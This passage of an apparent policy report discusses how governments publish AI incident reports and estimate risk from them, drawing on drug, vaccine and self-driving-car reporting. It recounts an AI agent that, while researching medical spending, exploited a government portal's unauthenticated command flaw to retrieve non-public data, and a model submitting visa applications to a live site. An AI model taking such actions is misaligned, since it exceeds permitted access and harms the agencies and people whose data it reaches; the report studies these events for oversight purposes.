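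European law is more open than California's in one respect. Under the EU's general law on access to its institutions' documents, a journalist can ask for an incident report, and the Commission has to justify a refusal. It would probably cite commercial interests or a continuing investigation. In practice, outsiders have learned about filings by asking the press office, as Euractiv did when it confirmed that OpenAI had filed nothing about RubyGems.

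New York and Illinois took up California's approach, but nobody will file a report under either law before 2027. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that a new unit in the Department of Financial Services would issue annual reports. A report on how developers are complying could easily contain very little about incidents. Insurers building risk models would be unwise to assume that all three states will publish comparable incident counts.

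Congress has not passed any of the bills to regulate frontier AI, so no federal statute requires an agency to publish AI incidents. A federal scheme might also reduce the number of incidents in California's annual report. SB 53 allows the Office to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if its standards are substantially equivalent or stricter and it addresses catastrophic risk. The substitute does not have to require reports to California, so a developer that followed it could stop filing with the state. The annual report would then omit that developer's incidents unless a federal agency passed them on.

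### What Australia released, and when

Australia had no AI incident law to apply when OpenAI's agent got into its Medicare statistics portal, so ministers and officials decided for themselves what to publish. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct the incident, which happened early on 19 June 2026. Somebody had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal, which belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme.

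OpenAI's security team documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company did not email Services Australia's inbox for security tip-offs from the public until 10 September. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The government took nine days from the email to tell the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

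OpenAI published the first account, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September. The company apologised, explained that the access had happened during internal training and evaluation, and described what it was changing.

The government had meanwhile ordered a rapid review. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the prime minister's department ran it with five other bodies, including Services Australia, the agency that had left the email unread for almost a day and a half and was now helping to assess the response. On 10 November ministers released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but withheld the report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested the reason was national security.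 At the same time, Defence Minister Richard Marles said that the unreleased report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place right now", which nobody outside government could check.

On 23 November, after a senator asked for it, the minister for government services tabled almost 100 pages of correspondence in parliament. The department has since put the review itself online, as PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*. The review finds both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government had designed its incident procedures for malicious attacks, and that they were not suited to identifying and handling a novel event like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. Marles may have been right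 about the technical defences, but his remark gave the public one favourable finding from a review that also contained unfavourable ones.

### What an outside company could learn from it

A private health insurer in Sydney that runs its own public statistics page would have learned very little about that page from the recommendations of 10 November, though it could have concluded that more regulation was coming. The recommendations are addressed to the government and include exchanging staff with AI firms, encouraging those firms to do safety work in Australia, considering mandatory incident reporting, and looking at criminal law reform.

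The email to Services Australia, which ABC News obtained, would have been far more useful to the insurer. OpenAI explained in it that the server would run commands the model submitted through the portal's public page without an account or password. The model could read parts of the internal program files and settings, list files, and create a small test file. The insurer's security staff could have checked their own page for the same weakness. The full review adds broader advice, such as replacing old technology, limiting the number of systems that face the internet, and rethinking which systems an autonomous agent might target. PM&C wrote this advice for government agencies, but most of it applies equally to an insurer.

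So the public learned the most practical detail from journalists, before the official findings that would have given it context came out. The planned legislation may not change this. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, lists six obligations the government is considering for AI companies. These include notifying the government rapidly of incidents and publishing their safety frameworks, but none would require the government to publish what companies tell it.

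### Information that helps attackers

National security is sometimes a good reason to withhold a finding. In October 2026, several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find vulnerabilities in a popular programming language. A flaw like that affects many sites at once. Publishing the details before a fix is available helps attackers, while site owners can do little except take their sites offline.

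The Medicare portal was a different case by November. Services Australia had confirmed the flaw in September and had already begun to fix it. The exact route in might still have helped someone attack another site built in the same way, but OpenAI's email had described that route in general terms anyway. It is hard to see what in the review's executive summary would help an attacker. (The body of the report may have contained more sensitive material in November, which would justify holding back those pages.)

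Many useful facts about an incident can be published with hardly any risk. In this case, the agent tried a second agency after failing at the first. Attackers gain nothing from knowing this, since trying another target is an obvious step, but agencies with similar data could respond by warning one another about failed attempts. Services Australia might have checked its logs in June if the institute had noticed the agent's attempt and passed on a warning.

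Some details should be kept secret for a long time. A hospital has no use for a prompt that reliably makes a model drop its safeguards, and the developer who can fix the problem already has the prompt or can receive it privately. Instructions for causing physical harm should also be kept secret for a long time.

Capable AI agents probably weaken the case for keeping ordinary software flaws secret. OpenAI's agent got into the portal while working on a question about medical spending, so an attacker with a similar agent could presumably have done the same. Secrecy then mostly keeps the information from defenders who aren't looking for the flaw. But a published method saves an attacker time and money, and small organisations are slow to fix flaws. It seems reasonable for an agency to say immediately what happened and which protection was missing, but withhold the details of the method until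 the affected organisations have had time to respond.

### Who receives the report

How freely an agency can publish depends partly on its other powers. In their comparison of nine safety-critical industries, Wei and Heim distinguish reporting systems run by regulators from those run by government agencies with no regulatory role. A regulator can compel a company to report, but it has a reason to keep the report confidential while a case against that company is open. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so it can promise confidentiality and then publish the accounts with the names removed, but it relies on people choosing to report.

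In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the attorney general enforces the law. These roles are not fully separate, because SB 53 also lets the attorney general pass incident reports on, which implies that he can obtain them. He is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. In the EU, the AI Office both receives reports and investigates the companies that send them.

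Sending incident reports to a body that isn't a regulator, as aviation does with NASA, would solve only part of the problem for frontier developers, because readers could still guess which company a published report was about. It would work much better for organisations that use AI, such as hospitals. There are thousands of hospitals, and an account of an agent that sent a patient's file to the wrong insurer could have come from any of them. An agency could publish such accounts in some detail without identifying anyone involved.

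### Telling some readers more than others

An agency that wants neither full publication nor full secrecy can use tiered access, which gives different readers different amounts of detail. In the Medicare case, the agency could have given the technical account to organisations with similar portals within days, the whole file to approved researchers, and a plain description to everyone else once the repair was finished.

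The simplest version is a delay, in which the agency sets a date for a report to become public unless the agency can show a continuing danger. Officials then have to justify keeping it secret any longer. The length of the delay matters more for AI than for most technologies. California's annual report in effect already delays release, since an incident that a developer reports in February will not appear until the following January. By then the developer may have replaced the model, and a customer who could have changed the settings in March will have been exposed for most of a year.

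Giving vetted researchers access works better when there are few incident reports. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers approved by a national regulator can already request data from the largest social media platforms to study risks to society. A researcher with similar access to AI incidents could read all nine reports from the invented year above and publish that six involved an agent with unrestricted internet access, without naming companies or including a table. SB 53 doesn't provide for researcher access. It lists only public officials as recipients of individual reports, and it restricts reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. Vetting also takes time, and an agency might be tempted to approve only researchers it likes.

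Trusted sharing groups, which are closed networks whose members exchange warnings on agreed terms, are faster. Each message often carries a label that limits who may see it. According to Cal OES, the cybersecurity centre that hosts California's AI reporting portal also offers the state's public bodies free membership of one such group, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center. SB 53 does not name this group as a recipient of incident reports, so the Office would probably have to write a separate warning without the confidential parts. A county hospital could receive that warning within days. A private clinic doesn't qualify for free membership, and if the label forbids members from passing the warning on, the clinic has to wait for whatever the state makes public.

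## How incident reports become estimates of risk

Suppose a government announces that it has received 30 reports of false medical advice from Assistant A and 45 from Assistant B. A hospital choosing between them could not tell from these counts alone which one gives false advice less often. B could have more reports because it gives bad advice more often, because more people use it, or because its users are more likely to complain. Trends over time are ambiguous in the same way. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* warns that readers of incident reports are likely to conclude that AI is becoming more hazardous when only its use has grown.

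### Dividing by the amount of use

A rate removes the effect of popularity:

rate = incidents ÷ amount of use

If people used A for 10 million sessions and B for 30 million, A had 3 reports per million sessions and B had 1.5, so the hospital should now prefer B. Counts this small are uncertain, but chance probably doesn't explain the gap. A's underlying rate is likely between 2.0 and 4.3 per million, and B's between 1.1 and 2.0.

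A rate doesn't correct for how readily people report. If A's users reported half of the bad advice they received and B's users reported a quarter, the real totals would be 60 and 180, and both assistants would fail 6 times per million sessions.

Turning incident counts into rates requires knowing how much a system is used, and self-driving cars in California are a rare case in which that figure is public. Companies that test there must report each collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year. *AI Incident Monitoring* used the mileage to calculate incident rates for December 2020 to November 2024. The monthly counts stayed flat while the cars drove more, so the rate per million miles fell. The paper concludes that more driving, rather than worse driving, accounts for the incidents. That is plausible, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274),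 so four years of data with reported mileage did not establish that the cars had become safer.

### Comparing shares of reports

Often nobody outside the company knows how much people use a system. Drug regulators have worked with the same gap for decades, since a report of a side effect doesn't reveal how many patients took the drug without trouble. One of their standard tools, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), needs only the reports. It compares how large a share of one product's reports concern a particular problem with the share for all other products. Here is an invented collection of 2,000 AI incident reports:

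| | False medical advice | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | a = 40 | b = 160 | 200 |
| All other systems | c = 60 | d = 1,740 | 1,800 |

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = (40 / 200) ÷ (60 / 1,800) = 6

False medical advice makes up 20% of the reports about System X and 3.3% of the reports about everything else, a ratio of about 6. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common rule for when such a ratio deserves attention. The ratio should be at least 2 and based on at least three reports, and a chi-square test, which measures how far the report counts differ from what chance would produce, should give at least 4. System X easily meets this rule, with a chi-square of about 102.

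Another measure, the information component, compares the observed number of reports with the expected number. Since 100 of the 2,000 reports concern false medical advice, a typical system with 200 reports would have 10 such reports. System X has 40, four times as many, so its information component is the base-2 logarithm of 4, which is 2. Analysts look more closely when the value is reliably above zero.

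Cutroneo and colleagues call a result like this a signal of disproportionate reporting, and they distinguish it from a risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A ratio of 6 does not mean that System X is six times as dangerous, or even that it is dangerous at all. People may ask it about their health more often than they ask other systems, or a newspaper story may have prompted its users to file reports. Reports on unrelated subjects also affect the ratio. If another 800 people complained that System X had been rude to them, false medical advice would account for only 40 of its 1,000 reports and the ratio would fall to 1.2, even though its medical answers had not changed.

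The ratio is best used as a quick way to decide which reports to read first. Someone with clinical knowledge then has to read the case descriptions and judge whether the drug could have caused the harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, leaves those descriptions out of its public data to protect patients, so outside researchers may have to file a freedom of information request to get them. Many published studies skip the case review. Some go on to treat the ratio as proof of harm or use it to rank drugs by safety, which critics call "pharmacovigilance syndrome".

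Pharmacovigilance researchers have tried to correct their field's practices. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes a checklist that 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on. It has 14 items, plus four for abstracts. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, an editorial on recent studies, recommends repeating an analysis in another country's database, because the ratio depends as much on how people report as on the drug.

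AI developers have too few critical safety incidents for this method to work. Cutroneo and colleagues consider a database of 500 reports small, and California might receive fewer than ten reports a year. Complaints from ordinary users of AI products could be numerous enough if a government collected them.

### Estimating what nobody reported

Neither a rate nor a reporting ratio accounts for incidents that are missing from the data. Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population by catching some fish, marking them, putting them back, and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. The same arithmetic can estimate the total number of incidents, including missing ones, from the overlap between two lists.

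In an invented case, a government agency has a list of 60 incidents and a consumer group has a list of 50, with 15 incidents on both. Together they have seen 95 different incidents. The agency's list includes 15 of the consumer group's 50, or 30%. If the agency catches 30% of all incidents, then its 60 must be 30% of 200:

estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ overlap = (60 × 50) ÷ 15 = 200

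About 105 incidents would therefore be on neither list. An overlap of 15 is small, so the estimate of the total is rough, with a 95% interval of about 130 to 260.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Real lists are not independent, and the error can go in both directions. Dramatic incidents tend to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. With 30 shared incidents instead of 15, the formula would give 100. Companies might also tell the agency in confidence about the incidents that the consumer group never hears of, which would make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. An overlap of 5 would give 600. The estimate is also too high if analysts fail to match records of the same incident. If the agency had removed so much detail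 that they recognised only 10 of the 15 shared incidents, they would estimate 300.

For AI, the obvious lists to compare are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. Both depend heavily on the news, so they probably share more incidents than independent lists would, and the result would be closer to a minimum than an estimate of the total. A better pair would be developers' reports to a government and reports from the organisations their agents reached. Both lists would still miss an agent that neither its developer nor the affected organisation had noticed.

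Medical researchers have measured under-reporting more directly by monitoring a group of patients intensively, counting the side effects, and checking how many were officially reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. In half of the studies, the figure was between 82% and 98%.

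Doctors often fail to report even serious drug reactions. In general practice, a median of 80% of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was also 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 episodes were reported to the national programme. By contrast, staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions.

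Multiplying a count of reports to correct for underreporting gives a range far too wide for comparing two products. If 94% of incidents go unreported, each report represents about 17 incidents. At 82% the figure is about 6, and at 98% it is 50, so Assistant A's 30 reports could represent anywhere from about 170 to 1,500 incidents.

High reporting rates are possible in some fields. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the US aviation regulator. Most of those reports come through one central system, and at least ten others contribute. A bird strike tends to leave evidence on the aircraft, and the crew has little reason to hide it. An AI agent's actions leave evidence in the developer's logs, but the developer may have many reasons to hide it.

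### From a report to a drug label

FDA has an established procedure for acting on reports of drug side effects. Patients, doctors and manufacturers submit the reports, which since March 2026 have gone into a database called the Adverse Event Monitoring System. FDA is moving reports on vaccines, medical devices and other products onto the same platform. Agency staff regularly examine the database and enter any potential signal of a serious risk in a tracking system. A 2007 law requires FDA to post new signals every quarter, before it has decided whether the drug caused the problem. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* lists the possible outcomes of an evaluation: no action, a change to the drug's label, a risk management plan, further data collection, or suspension or withdrawal from the market.

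The FDA's list for January to March 2026 has 20 entries, from seizures to discoloured semen. By early June the agency had closed two without action and was still evaluating the other 18. A doctor who reads the list learns of a suspected risk early, but may have to wait a long time to find out whether it is real.

*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed the 603 safety signals, or suspected risks, that FDA posted from 2008 to 2019. FDA had resolved 413 of them by December 2021, and 319 of those, or 77%, led to a new label. It is much less clear how often the new labels were right. The study found relevant published research on 57 resolved signals from 2014 and 2015, but that research supported FDA's decision in only 17 cases. The study suggests that either FDA relies on evidence it doesn't publish or it needs to evaluate signals more thoroughly. Outsiders therefore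 often cannot check whether a label is right. Weak support from the literature doesn't prove a label wrong, since 70% of the publications described only single cases or small groups.

FDA's investigation of GLP-1 drugs, the class of diabetes and weight-loss medicines that includes Wegovy, went much further than most. In July 2023 the agency began to examine reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking the drugs. Individual clinical trials had too few cases for a firm answer, so it combined 91 trials, with 107,910 patients, and found no increased risk (FDA 2026).

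It then turned to Sentinel, its system for studying insurance claims and other health records. Sentinel Initiative's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2023) describes a distributed database, in which the organisations that hold the records keep them and run FDA's analyses themselves. Because the records cover patients who had no side effects as well as those who did, Sentinel supplies the denominator that voluntary reports lack. Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* gives the rates for patients with type 2 diabetes, adjusted for differences between the groups:

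| Drug class | Intentional self-harm per 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|
| GLP-1 drugs | 1.13 |
| SGLT-2 inhibitors | 1.22 |
| DPP-4 inhibitors | 1.37 |

The risk among GLP-1 users was 0.93 times that among users of SGLT-2 inhibitors (95% interval 0.81 to 1.08), which is consistent with no difference. In January 2026, FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from three weight-loss drugs. The drugs had carried the warning since their approval because of experience with older weight-loss medicines. The 2023 reports did not cause the warning, but they prompted the investigation that led to its removal two and a half years later.

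Regulators still rely on reports, rather than usage data, to notice new problems. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* cites a review of more than 2,400 drug safety signals. Epidemiological data produced 2.9% of them, and most of those were follow-ups to signals first seen elsewhere. FDA also searched Sentinel for unknown side effects of three drugs and found no new signals. An AI regulator with excellent usage statistics would still need people to report new problems.

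### How readers mistook vaccine reports for proof

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) accepts reports from anyone about any health problem that follows a vaccination, and the government publishes the data. Some of those problems would have happened without the vaccine. In a hypothetical example, if 10 million older people receive a vaccine and 1% of such people die in an ordinary year, about 1,900 will die within a week of their injection even if the vaccine caused no deaths. All of those deaths could be accurately reported to VAERS.

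Campaigners have used VAERS totals as if the vaccine had caused every reported case. TribLive describes how Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group, put correct VAERS figures under misleading headlines, such as "VAERS Reports of Deaths After Covid Near 16,000". Some of this use has appeared in published research, including a 2021 study of VAERS and sudden infant death that the journal later retracted. In June 2026, according to Techdirt, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., demanded that the journal's editor explain the retraction.

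Critics can also dispute the screening method. In September 2026 *The BMJ*, a leading medical journal, published an investigation alleging that FDA's algorithm for spotting signals after COVID vaccination was flawed and that the agency had ignored the problem. Gorski (2026), in *Once again, The BMJ, wittingly or unwittingly, reinforces an antivax narrative*, accuses the journal of amplifying an old anti-vaccine story. An agency that screened AI incidents with reporting ratios could expect similar disputes, and would find it easier to defend its work if it had published its method and thresholds before its first results.

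Above its quarterly list, FDA states that a listing does not mean the drug has the risk, and that the agency is not suggesting that patients stop taking it. An experiment on VAERS came close to testing whether such caveats work. In *Increasing Vaccine Acceptance*, Scherer, Shaffer and colleagues (2015) tested whether showing people the data would increase their trust. They gave some participants an ordinary vaccine information statement. Others also learned how VAERS works and saw summary figures, and a further group read detailed reports of individual incidents.

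The summary figures slightly raised people's willingness to vaccinate, but the detailed reports sharply lowered it, along with trust in the government's statement that vaccines are safe. Scherer, quoted in Infection Control Today, said this happened even though most participants thought the vaccines had caused hardly any of the deaths. A caveat about causation would therefore have repeated what most of these readers already accepted.

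An experiment from the Annenberg Public Policy Center found a similar effect with video. A mother's account of a side effect made no significant difference by itself, but a pro-vaccination message from the scientist Anthony Fauci was less effective on some measures when people saw her account first.

Both experiments measured attitudes to vaccines, but a security engineer reading about an AI agent has a different decision to make. An engineer who overreacts might restrict an agent more than necessary, which usually does less harm than a parent refusing a vaccine. The engineer also needs the kind of detailed account that misled the public in the VAERS experiment. A government could put the rate and a short explanation on the page that most people will see, and put the individual accounts on a linked page for readers who want to learn from them.

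AI incident data has already led to one misunderstanding of this kind. *AI Incident Monitoring* reports that in 2026 a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

### Tracking AI incidents in phases

*AI Incident Monitoring* proposes a way to describe AI risks without exact rates. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies had unreliable case counts but still had to act, so they described outbreaks by phase. The paper adapts this to six phases for a type of AI incident:

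1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has observed an incident.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: incidents increase faster than use of the system.
4. Endemic, unmitigated: the rate settles at a high level.
5. Endemic, mitigated: incidents continue, but less often and with less harm.
6. Rare, mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work.

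A problem's phase suggests how officials might respond. They might only monitor a rare problem but investigate an expanding one. To choose the phase, analysts correct the incident counts for reporting delays, divide them by some measure of use, and adjust for media attention.

The paper tested this on self-driving cars, for which California's compulsory collision reports provide a record close to the truth. The number of incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come from the news, correlated only weakly with the number of official collisions (0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match). When the researchers used each source separately to assign a phase to every month, the two agreed in only 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

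They propose that experts should choose the phase, using the statistics as one input. To demonstrate this, they used the database's reports on self-driving cars to pick out three turning points: the first Waymo incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's exit in 2023. These choices are sensible, but the team already knew the industry's history and had the official record for comparison. A panel would have to make such choices without knowing the outcome.

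The paper also applies its labels inconsistently. It places self-driving cars in "rapid expansion" as of February 2025 because more of them are on the road, but its definition of that label requires incidents to grow faster than use.

A second test, on deepfakes, had no official record. The researchers estimated exposure from the number of stars that users had given eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged. The finding held when they varied their settings, but that offers limited reassurance because every version used the same news-based incidents, and stars reflect programmers' interest more than use of the tools. Under their rules, the later period counted as "endemic, mitigated", but they chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure was working. The choice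 is defensible, but it rests on the researchers' judgment, so a bank would be wrong to treat the label as a measurement.

### One incident, many incidents and how to sort them

Sidhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of analysis. Single-incident analysis reconstructs what happened and why, which is what a hospital needs when it investigates its own agent. One framework for AI agents covers causes in the system itself (such as its training data), in its circumstances (such as the tools it could use), and in errors of reasoning (such as misreading a request). Analysts use cross-incident analysis to find patterns in a whole collection of incidents, including recurring causes. An insurer setting premiums for a thousand hospitals needs mostly this kind.

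Cross-incident analysis depends on everyone sorting incidents in the same way. Drug safety has a shared medical dictionary for this, though even there one label may list "acute kidney injury" where a database also has "subacute kidney injury". AI has several competing taxonomies. They include two from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and one called Goals, Methods, and Failures. Applied to the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted, they might give these results:

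| Taxonomy | What it classifies | The visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods, and Failures | The system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause of failure | A language model filling in forms, with a cause marked "potential" until someone confirms it |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what caused the event, whether on purpose, and when | The AI, probably by accident, with the timing unclear because a test reached a live website |
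| CSET AI Harm Framework | Tangible and intangible harm, actual or possible | Probably no tangible harm |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Seven domains of risk with 24 subdomains | Probably a failure of AI system safety |

Sidhu and colleagues think this variety can be useful, since the taxonomies help answer different questions and a database can apply several at once. In practice, the AI Incident Database has not applied any of them to its whole collection, although *AI Incident Monitoring* used a language model to sort the 1,200 incidents it took from the database into MIT's categories. Taxonomies also become outdated, and one built around the technology of ten years ago would put most of today's incidents under "other".

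Inconsistent sorting distorts the reporting ratio more than a poor taxonomy does. Suppose a new rule moved half of all reports of false medical advice into a category for users who trust AI too much. False medical advice would then account for 20 of System X's 200 reports and 30 of the other systems' 1,800, so the ratio would still be 6. If only the company behind System X sorted its reports that way, the ratio would fall to 3. A company that chooses its own categories can therefore make its record look better without changing its product.

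These totals also depend on whether a repeated failure counts once or many times, which is still unsettled. The choice matters especially when one model gives the same bad advice to thousands of people. An agency could record both the number of distinct failures and how many times each one happened, and let readers choose which to use.

### The missing usage data

Drug regulators can turn to insurance records when reports worry them, but no comparable source exists for AI. Stein and colleagues list data that governments could start asking for, including how many requests a model handles in total and by industry and region, what the requests are for, and how often an application lets a model use tools such as a web browser.

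Which sessions to count depends on the purpose of the estimate. Suppose Assistant A had 10 million sessions, 6 million of them about health, and Assistant B had 30 million, 3 million of them about health. With 30 reports of false medical advice about A and 45 about B, B has more reports but a lower rate across all sessions, at 1.5 per million compared with 3 for A. For a hospital, the rate per million health sessions is more relevant, and it is 15 for B and 5 for A.

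Sessions are a poor denominator for agents, since one session may involve a single step or a week of work. Runs or hours of operation would be better, perhaps with separate figures for agents that could and could not reach the internet. Developers can produce such figures. OpenAI found the Medicare incident by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, so it must know roughly how many there were.

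Governments have ways to get this information. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it require businesses to answer surveys. Stein and colleagues note that voluntary requests are more flexible but depend on goodwill, so the most cooperative companies may be overrepresented in the data.

Sentinel suggests a way to collect usage data without exposing users' conversations or developers' commercial secrets. A regulator could ask every developer the same question, such as how many health conversations users had with its models in March, and each developer could search its own logs and return only a number. The regulator could then publish the industry's combined rate without revealing any company's market share. The regulator would need a way to audit the answers, because a developer that overstated its usage would appear safer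 than it was.

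## Public records of individual failures: car crashes and medical devices

The United States publishes records of individual incidents involving cars and medical devices, two fields where automated systems are already in daily use. Both sets name the manufacturer, and anyone can download them. The car crash records are the best available test of what such publication achieves, because outsiders have worked with them for five years, though mostly without the usage data needed to calculate rates.

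### What carmakers must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, has collected the crash records since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order applies to 106 named companies, including carmakers, parts suppliers and robotaxi operators, and covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in Waymo's driverless taxis. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but a person must watch the road throughout. Companies must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it handed control back to the driver just before the collision.

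The deadlines in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) run from when the company learns of the crash:

| Crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Other damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
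| Other damage up to $1,000 | 15th of the next month, if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

The time limit for reporting starts when a company learns of an incident, even if only from an unverified customer complaint, lawsuit or news story. Companies that fail to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

NHTSA releases the reports as spreadsheets every month. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists the contents, which include the company, the model, the month, the road conditions and a written narrative of the crash. The agency removes personal information, such as the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. Companies can claim confidentiality only for the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was in the conditions it was designed for. NHTSA withholds whatever a company properly claims as confidential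 until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on the claim.

### The 2025 amendment

NHTSA eased the order in 2025, although early that year some people had expected the new administration to repeal it, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. From June 2025 companies had five days rather than one to report the worst crashes. They no longer had to report many minor bumps, driver assistance crashes in which the only trigger was a tow-away, or crashes that another company had already reported. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline kept company staff on call at weekends, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. This is a reasonable argument, but the new thresholds mean that crash counts from before and after the change aren't directly comparable, so a researcher who sees fewer crashes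 after June 2025 can't assume that the cars improved.

In 2026 NHTSA sought approval to continue the collection for three more years. Most of the 14 comments supported this but asked for changes, and NHTSA made none. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency declined to collect mileage because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare technologies, and declined to require reports of near misses because of the burden on companies. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year and plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give commenters another chance to ask for changes.

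### Finding the missing miles

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published the most careful outside study in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined whether driverless cars crash less often than people do. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing updates and duplicates left 977 separate incidents. After reading the narratives, they excluded 239 incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or the event was too minor to count as a crash, such as a parking gate's arm touching a car. They also excluded two incidents with incomplete narratives, which left 736.

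Most of those were still too minor to compare with crashes by human drivers, who rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. So the three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on it. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

Only Waymo published enough mileage for a rate. Collision Repair Mag gives the counts behind the comparison:

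| | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | 64 | Almost 50 million | About 1.3 |
| Human drivers, same areas | 900,509 | About 222 billion | About 4.1 |

Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate. The result depends on the researchers' judgment of which crashes people would report, but a small error in that judgment would not erase the difference. Waymo would have needed about 200 police-reportable crashes to match the human rate, more than three times as many as they counted. The results for single cities are less certain. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. Counting about 50% more Waymo crashes in San Francisco would have erased the advantage there. In Austin the cars had driven only about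 555,000 miles. Human drivers at the four-city average rate would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one Waymo crash more or less would have changed the result greatly.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two further limits. The study left out freeways, where Waymo was not running driverless cars at the time and where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Driverless cars also often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury. That probably explains some of the 81% reduction in injury crashes, though not the reduction in crashes.

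Teoh and colleagues describe two other approaches that Waymo's own researchers had already taken to the problem. One was to add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total, which assumes that those crashes resemble the minor ones in Waymo's reports. The other was to compare only crashes in which someone was badly hurt or an airbag deployed, since few of those go unreported, but this leaves far fewer crashes to count. Waymo's 2025 study covered 56.7 million driverless miles. The company has since updated its figures, and eWeek reported the later headline result under the title *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*.

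The company and the insurers' institute therefore agree that Waymo's cars crash less. Their studies are not fully independent, because both used Waymo's mileage figures. If Waymo overstated its miles, both studies would understate its cars' crash rate.

### How comparisons go wrong

A reader who skipped the narratives could reach the opposite conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses Waymo's mileage announcements to estimate that its cars covered 100 to 130 million miles in four cities during the study period, and calculates 4.8 to 6.3 reported crashes per million miles. That rate is a sensible input for an insurer, which also pays for minor damage such as dented sensors. But it is higher than the human rate of 4.1 in the IIHS study, so comparing the two directly would make Waymo's cars look worse than human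 drivers.

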